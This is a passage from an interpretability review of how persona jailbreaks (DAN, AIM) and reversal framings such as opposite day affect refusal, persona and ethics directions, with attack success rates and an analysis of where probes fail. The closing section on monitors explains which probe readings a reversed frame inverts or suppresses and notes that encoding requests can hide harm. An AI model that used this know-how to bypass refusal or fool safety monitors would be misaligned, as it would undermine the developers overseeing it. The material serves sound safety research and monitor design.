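| Correction | Falcon-Mamba 7B, DAN-type persona | Mistral 7B, AIM-type persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Remove the persona direction | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
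| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The 38.0% for strengthening refusal is higher than the earlier 30.0% because this comparison used a weaker, single-layer version of the correction.

Removing the persona alone barely restored refusal, which suggests that refusal didn't disappear only because the persona had replaced the Assistant. But the persona still mattered, since removing it helped a great deal once the researchers had also strengthened refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, removing the persona alone lowered the success rate by 2.0 points, and strengthening refusal alone lowered it by 43.5. If these effects simply added up, the two changes together would have left a success rate of 36.0%, about twice the actual figure. In Mistral, adding the effects would have left 76.0%, compared with an actual 5.0%. The persona and the loss of refusal seem to be partly separate changes that reinforce each other, much as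 the persona, scenario and closing instructions did in the professional role-plays.

The "persona" label is imprecise because the direction contains everything the prompt adds to a request, including the prompt's length, tone and instructions. The direction also differs from the Assistant Axis, and removing it may leave other traces of the character in the model. Lu and colleagues prevented more than half of harmful replies by holding models near the Assistant, without separately strengthening refusal, so a better measure of the character might have given a different result.

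In transformers, the geometry depends on where the researchers measure it. In the residual stream, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was +0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B and +0.74 in Mistral 7B. Taken literally, this means the persona prompt pushes these models towards refusal, the opposite of a jailbreak's expected effect, possibly because the prompt itself looks harmful. In both models, a detector trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template. The persona direction could then reflect how harmful the template looks as well as the character it describes.

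At the output of the attention component, before a layer adds it to the residual stream, the refusal and persona directions were nearly at right angles. For the DAN-type prompt, their cosine was −0.11 in Mistral and +0.08 in Llama. The angle affects how well a researcher can correct both at once. If a researcher adds one unit of refusal and then removes everything along a persona direction whose cosine with refusal is *c*, the remaining push along refusal is 1 − *c*². For the AIM-type prompt on Mistral, *c* was +0.76 in the residual stream, which leaves 0.42 of the push. At the attention output, *c* was −0.02, which leaves nearly all of it.

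The experimental result matched this calculation. The combined correction reduced the attack's success rate to 5.0% with directions from the attention output, but left it at 100% in the residual stream. However, strong steering in the residual stream often produced broken text, which the judge tended to count as compliance, so the attack may not always have produced a usable answer.

The two-part correction was also much less effective for the DAN-type prompt on Mistral, where it lowered the success rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%. It failed in different ways on two other models, RWKV-6 (a recurrent network) and Zamba2 (which combines attention with a state-space design). Even the same persona prompt may therefore work by different routes in different models.

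## Does the model's judgement of harm reverse, or only what it does with it?

Two results seem to conflict on whether framings reverse a model's moral judgement. On opposite day, a direction that Lampinen and colleagues had fitted to answers about ethics changed sign, so unethical answers scored as the ethical ones, which suggests that the judgement itself reversed. In the professional role-plays that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote, the internal contrast between harmful and benign requests, measured at the request, was nearly as strong as without a role-play. These role-plays seem to leave the judgement intact and only stop it from causing a refusal.

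Both groups studied Qwen3 14B, and it showed both patterns, so a difference between models doesn't fully explain the conflict. Its ethics reading is noisy, though, because it answered only 73 to 78% of plain ethics questions correctly. The two groups also measured different things, at different tokens and under different kinds of framing, and the ethics direction may measure something other than ethics.

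### The request and the answer

The opposite-day reading is taken from the "Yes" or "No" in the reply and the role-play reading from the tokens of the request, so both could be accurate within a single conversation. If a user asks on opposite day whether stealing from a friend is wrong, the model could represent the theft as wrong while processing the question, then represent "No" as the right thing to say.

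The judgement could also have reversed earlier, at the question, since the game is announced before the question and can affect the model's states there. Neither study shows whether it did, because Lampinen and colleagues measured their ethics direction only on the answer, and Chowdhury and colleagues didn't use a reversal game.

Measuring harmfulness during the answer instead of the request doesn't by itself reverse the result. When Chua and colleagues measured it during the answer, it was high under the DAN persona, just as it was for plain harmful requests. However, the direction they used comes from contrasting harmful replies with benign ones, so it may track what the text is about rather than the model's judgement of it.

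The contrast measured at the request has a similar weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues average the model's states over the words of the request, which are the same inside a role-play as outside it. Harmful and benign requests use different words, such as "bomb" and "candle", so part of the contrast would remain even if the model no longer judged the request at all. Chowdhury and colleagues matched each pair of requests for topic and form, but some words must differ for one request to be harmful and the other benign. The scores come from late layers, where the identity of a word probably matters less, but the scores still don't show whether the model judges the request dangerous or only recognises a dangerous word.

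Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that a harmfulness direction represents a judgement, because steering along it changed the model's answer when they asked whether a request could cause harm. But they didn't use a role-play or a reversal game, so their result doesn't show that the judgement stays the same in either one.

### Which answer is right and which act is harmful

Another difference is that the ethics direction separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas a harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. These distinctions don't always match, because a model can give the right answer about a harmful act.

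| Question | The act | Usual answer | Answer on opposite day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to poison a neighbour's dog? | Harmful | Yes | No |
| Is it wrong to walk a neighbour's dog? | Harmless | No | Yes |

The game changes only the last column. To fill it in, a player has to know the usual answer, which depends on whether the act is harmful. If the model's moral judgement also reversed, the two reversals would cancel out. A model that sincerely thought poisoning dogs was fine would have "No" as its real answer, so in the game it would say "Yes".

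A reversed answer therefore means that exactly one reversal took place. Either the model's judgement has reversed and it is answering sincerely, or its judgement is intact and it is reversing its answer to follow the rule. Both cases produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal states.

### Explicit reversal and ordinary roles

An opposite-day prompt includes an instruction to reverse, but a military briefing doesn't. The contrast between harmful and benign requests could therefore remain under the briefing but disappear in a prompt set on a planet where cruelty is a virtue.

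But a prompt can make a probe give wrong results without telling the model to reverse anything. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The prompts described the persona but could not tell the model how to answer or state the persona's beliefs about the facts in question. One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the opposite-day study.

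The researchers then tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on the models' answers. Many failed to flag the personas' falsehoods. The probes did worst when the true answer and the persona's answer both followed the same persona prompt. Without this control, a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used, since the false answers always follow a persona prompt and the true ones always follow the instruction to be a helpful assistant.

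Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe that was less easily misled. Its readings hardly changed when Llama 3.3 70B played historical characters. On a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the reading for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The largest shift, 0.28, was in a model that training had made emergently misaligned, for false statements about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities.

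This is the closest any of these experiments comes to changing what a model holds to be true on a morally charged subject. It took training rather than a prompt, and the statements still moved less than a third of the way from false to true.

### The answer the conversation calls for

The difference between a game and a role doesn't fully explain the conflict, because a role alone can mislead many probes. How the probe was trained also matters. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their "ethics" direction may really track which answer the model treats as correct behaviour in the conversation.

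A small invented example shows how such a probe could flip while the model's moral judgement stays the same. Suppose the state on an answer contains two signals. The signal *t* is +1 if the answer is ethical and −1 if it isn't, and *e* is +1 if the conversation calls for that answer and −1 if it doesn't. In ordinary conversation *t* and *e* always agree, so a probe can use either or both. Suppose that training produces the score

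3*e* + *t*

In ordinary conversation, the ethical answer scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the unethical one −4, for a margin of 8. On opposite day, the game calls for the unethical answer, so the ethical one scores −3 + 1 = −2 and the unethical one 3 − 1 = 2. The margin is now −4, even though *t* hasn't changed for either answer.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this kind of confusion by building three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, a persona privately believes something false without having been told to express it.

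The remaining set is close to a reversal game. The prompt states a scoring rule that rewards false answers and gives examples that follow it, so a false answer becomes more likely than a true one. Each of the eight probes failed on at least one of the three sets. Many strongly tracked obedience to the instruction or the likelihood of the answer.

The same thing can happen in a conversation with no persona or game. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe after the first turn of a dialogue, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

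We would therefore expect this flip in the ethics direction if the model had only changed which answer it was supposed to give. The flip would also occur if the model's moral judgement had reversed, so this probe can't distinguish the two.

### Fitting a probe that survives the reversal

Lampinen and colleagues trained their second factuality probe on opposite-day conversations as well as ordinary ones, and it found a direction in Gemma's internal states that stayed correct under the reversal. In the invented example, this training makes *e* useless to the probe, because *e* agrees with the label in half of the conversations and contradicts it in the other half, so the probe has to rely on *t*. The probe's success is good evidence that the game didn't erase the facts, since no choice of training examples would let a probe recover facts that were no longer there.

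In a similar remedy, von Klinski and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction. It separated truth from falsehood better than the earlier probes across the persona tests and the three confounder tests, and it passed all three confounder tests. So a model playing a flat-earther still retains at least some information about what the default Assistant would consider true.

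However, Lampinen and colleagues fitted their second probe only for factuality. Their only ethics direction comes from ordinary conversations alone, so the inference that the game left the information intact doesn't extend to ethics.

There is some reason to expect that Gemma has an ethics direction that the game does not reverse. It answered more than 97% of the plain ethics questions correctly, so its answers were about as settled as those on basic science, and it would need them to play the game. But in other settings, moral answers seem less firmly anchored than factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compares how models respond when a user pushes them towards or away from the benchmark's answer. On factual questions, they complied more often when the push was towards the right answer. On moral questions, they complied with helpful and misleading pushes at nearly the same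 rate, and more capable models were no less vulnerable to misleading ones. Asking the models to reason step by step increased both kinds of compliance.

That experiment measured behaviour under social pressure, not internal states in a game. A model might represent the moral answer internally and still readily change its output. Even so, the result is a reason to test ethical judgements separately instead of assuming that they work like factual ones.

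A simple test would be to add ethics questions from opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data, always label the ethical answer as ethical, and try the retrained probe on questions it hadn't seen. If it succeeded, that would show that the model's states still distinguish ethical answers from unethical ones during the game. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't find.

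Even a successful probe would need testing on other framings. In the long role-plays, the second factuality probe, which was trained on opposite-day examples, flipped in much the same way as one trained without them. Training on one explicit reversal therefore did little or nothing to prevent flipping in role-play.

### What a direction's label is worth

A direction labelled "ethics", "harmfulness" or "refusal" may instead track the style and grammatical form of the examples used to find it. Harmful requests in safety datasets are often commands or questions about how to do something. If the harmless examples are phrased differently, a probe can learn the phrasing and appear to have learned harm. A refusal direction can have the same problem, because it also comes from comparing harmful and harmless examples.

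*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for malicious requests on models from three families. The probes scored more than 98% on new examples from their training datasets. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests with something innocent but kept the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled 63 to 92% of these innocent requests as malicious. When they paraphrased the same innocent requests to remove the original phrasing, the probes classed 83 to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

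The probes also missed harmful requests in unfamiliar datasets. Those trained to separate a set of forbidden questions from harmless instructions detected only 0.4 to 15.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. This may be because AdvBench consists mostly of commands, which would make its requests resemble the harmless instructions. A misplaced cut-off could also have lowered the scores, but it would not explain why paraphrasing affected the innocent requests so much.

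These experiments show what the probes learned from badly matched data, not that models lack a concept of harm. The objection about register applies much less to the matched requests that Chowdhury and colleagues used, because both requests in each pair have the same grammatical form, but the objection about individual words still applies. Nobody independently validated the benign versions. The researchers found afterwards that one was still harmful and another was malformed, though excluding both hardly changed the results of their later interventions.

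"Ethics" may be an even less reliable label. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models using pairs of phrases that differ in one respect. The difference was moral in some pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence in others. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

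For each model, the researchers had already found the ten attention heads that most affected its moral answers. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect for the other standards as for morality when the prompt contained the word "morally", and nearly the same share when it didn't. Removing them took away 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in a separate ethics benchmark, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The heads therefore affected evaluation in general. The sparse-autoencoder features that the researchers had identified as moral responded mostly to the word "morally".

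Liga and colleagues did not test reversed norms, and their prompts were sentences to complete rather than conversations. But their result makes it less surprising that "ethics" and "factuality" flipped together on opposite day. Both probes may have detected a general signal for the better answer.

Ethics probes also transfer poorly between areas of ethics. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained separate probes on questions about duty, consequences, virtue, justice and everyday morality. In Llama 3.3 70B, the everyday morality probe did little better than chance on questions about justice, though its predictions remained highly confident. The researchers later found that their probes depended partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. A probe's confidence in an unfamiliar setting is therefore weak evidence that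 its reading is correct.

Truth probes have been studied for longer, with mixed results. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context irrelevant to a sentence's truth can still considerably shift the sentence's position along a truth direction. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam itself. A direction can generalise well to new subjects and still fail when the conversation changes what counts as a good answer.

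### Monitors inside a reversed frame

Developers can use probes to monitor a running model and, for instance, stop a conversation when a reading suggests harm or dishonesty. Inside a reversed frame, some of these readings would probably stay useful, others would disappear, and at least one could be inverted.

| What the monitor reads | Likely reading in a reversed frame | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
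| Truth or ethics on the answer, fitted on ordinary conversations | Reversed | Bad answers look good |
| Truth on the answer, fitted on reversed conversations as well | Correct for similar games | Long role-plays can still flip it |
| Refusal just before the answer | Low if the jailbreak works | Looks like a harmless request |
| Harmfulness at the request | Probably high | Rewriting or encoding the request can hide the harm |
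| Harmfulness on the answer | Probably high | The model has already begun to answer |
| Signs of a jailbreak prompt | High if the framing resembles known jailbreaks | May flag harmless games |

The reversed reading is the most dangerous, because the monitor would approve false or unethical answers and flag correct ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that the problem persists with Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth-like direction without human labels for which answers are true. After a long conversation, the directions it found often did worse than chance even on general science questions.

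A refusal reading fails less dramatically. It indicates whether the model is about to refuse, so when a framing has removed the refusal, the reading is as low as it would be for a harmless request.

The harmfulness signal at the request is a better candidate for the model's judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector, Latent Guard, which also recognises harmless requests that a model has wrongly refused. There is evidence that the signal survives persona prompts, persuasion and professional roles. It is reasonable to guess that it also survives in an inverted world, but this still needs to be tested. Attacks that disguise the request can suppress the signal, as CodeAttack does.

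There is a better reason to expect a measure of harmfulness taken on the answer to hold up under an inverted framing. Instructions are useful to an attacker only if they work outside the story, so a monitor that tracks what the text would enable someone to do wouldn't depend on whether the model approves of it. But a monitor that averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, as Chua and colleagues do, would let part of the reply through before the check was complete, unless the developer held the text back until then.

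A monitor could also look for the framing itself. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found internal patterns that distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones, even in base models, which have had no safety training. The patterns therefore can't depend on a learned refusal, and may partly reflect the style of the prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis then skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed, which blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. Whether such a monitor could tell an attack from a child's game of opposite day depends on which benign prompts its developers include in training.

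Retraining the monitored model can also make a probe outdated. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth direction in the misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the one in the original model. Developers would need to recheck their probes after each round of fine-tuning.

To detect prompts that reverse the rules, a developer could compare two probes, one fitted only on ordinary conversations and the other on both ordinary and reversed ones. The probes should agree in normal use. On opposite day they would disagree, because the first tracks the answer the conversation calls for and the second tracks the truth. This check would miss a role-play that flips both probes.
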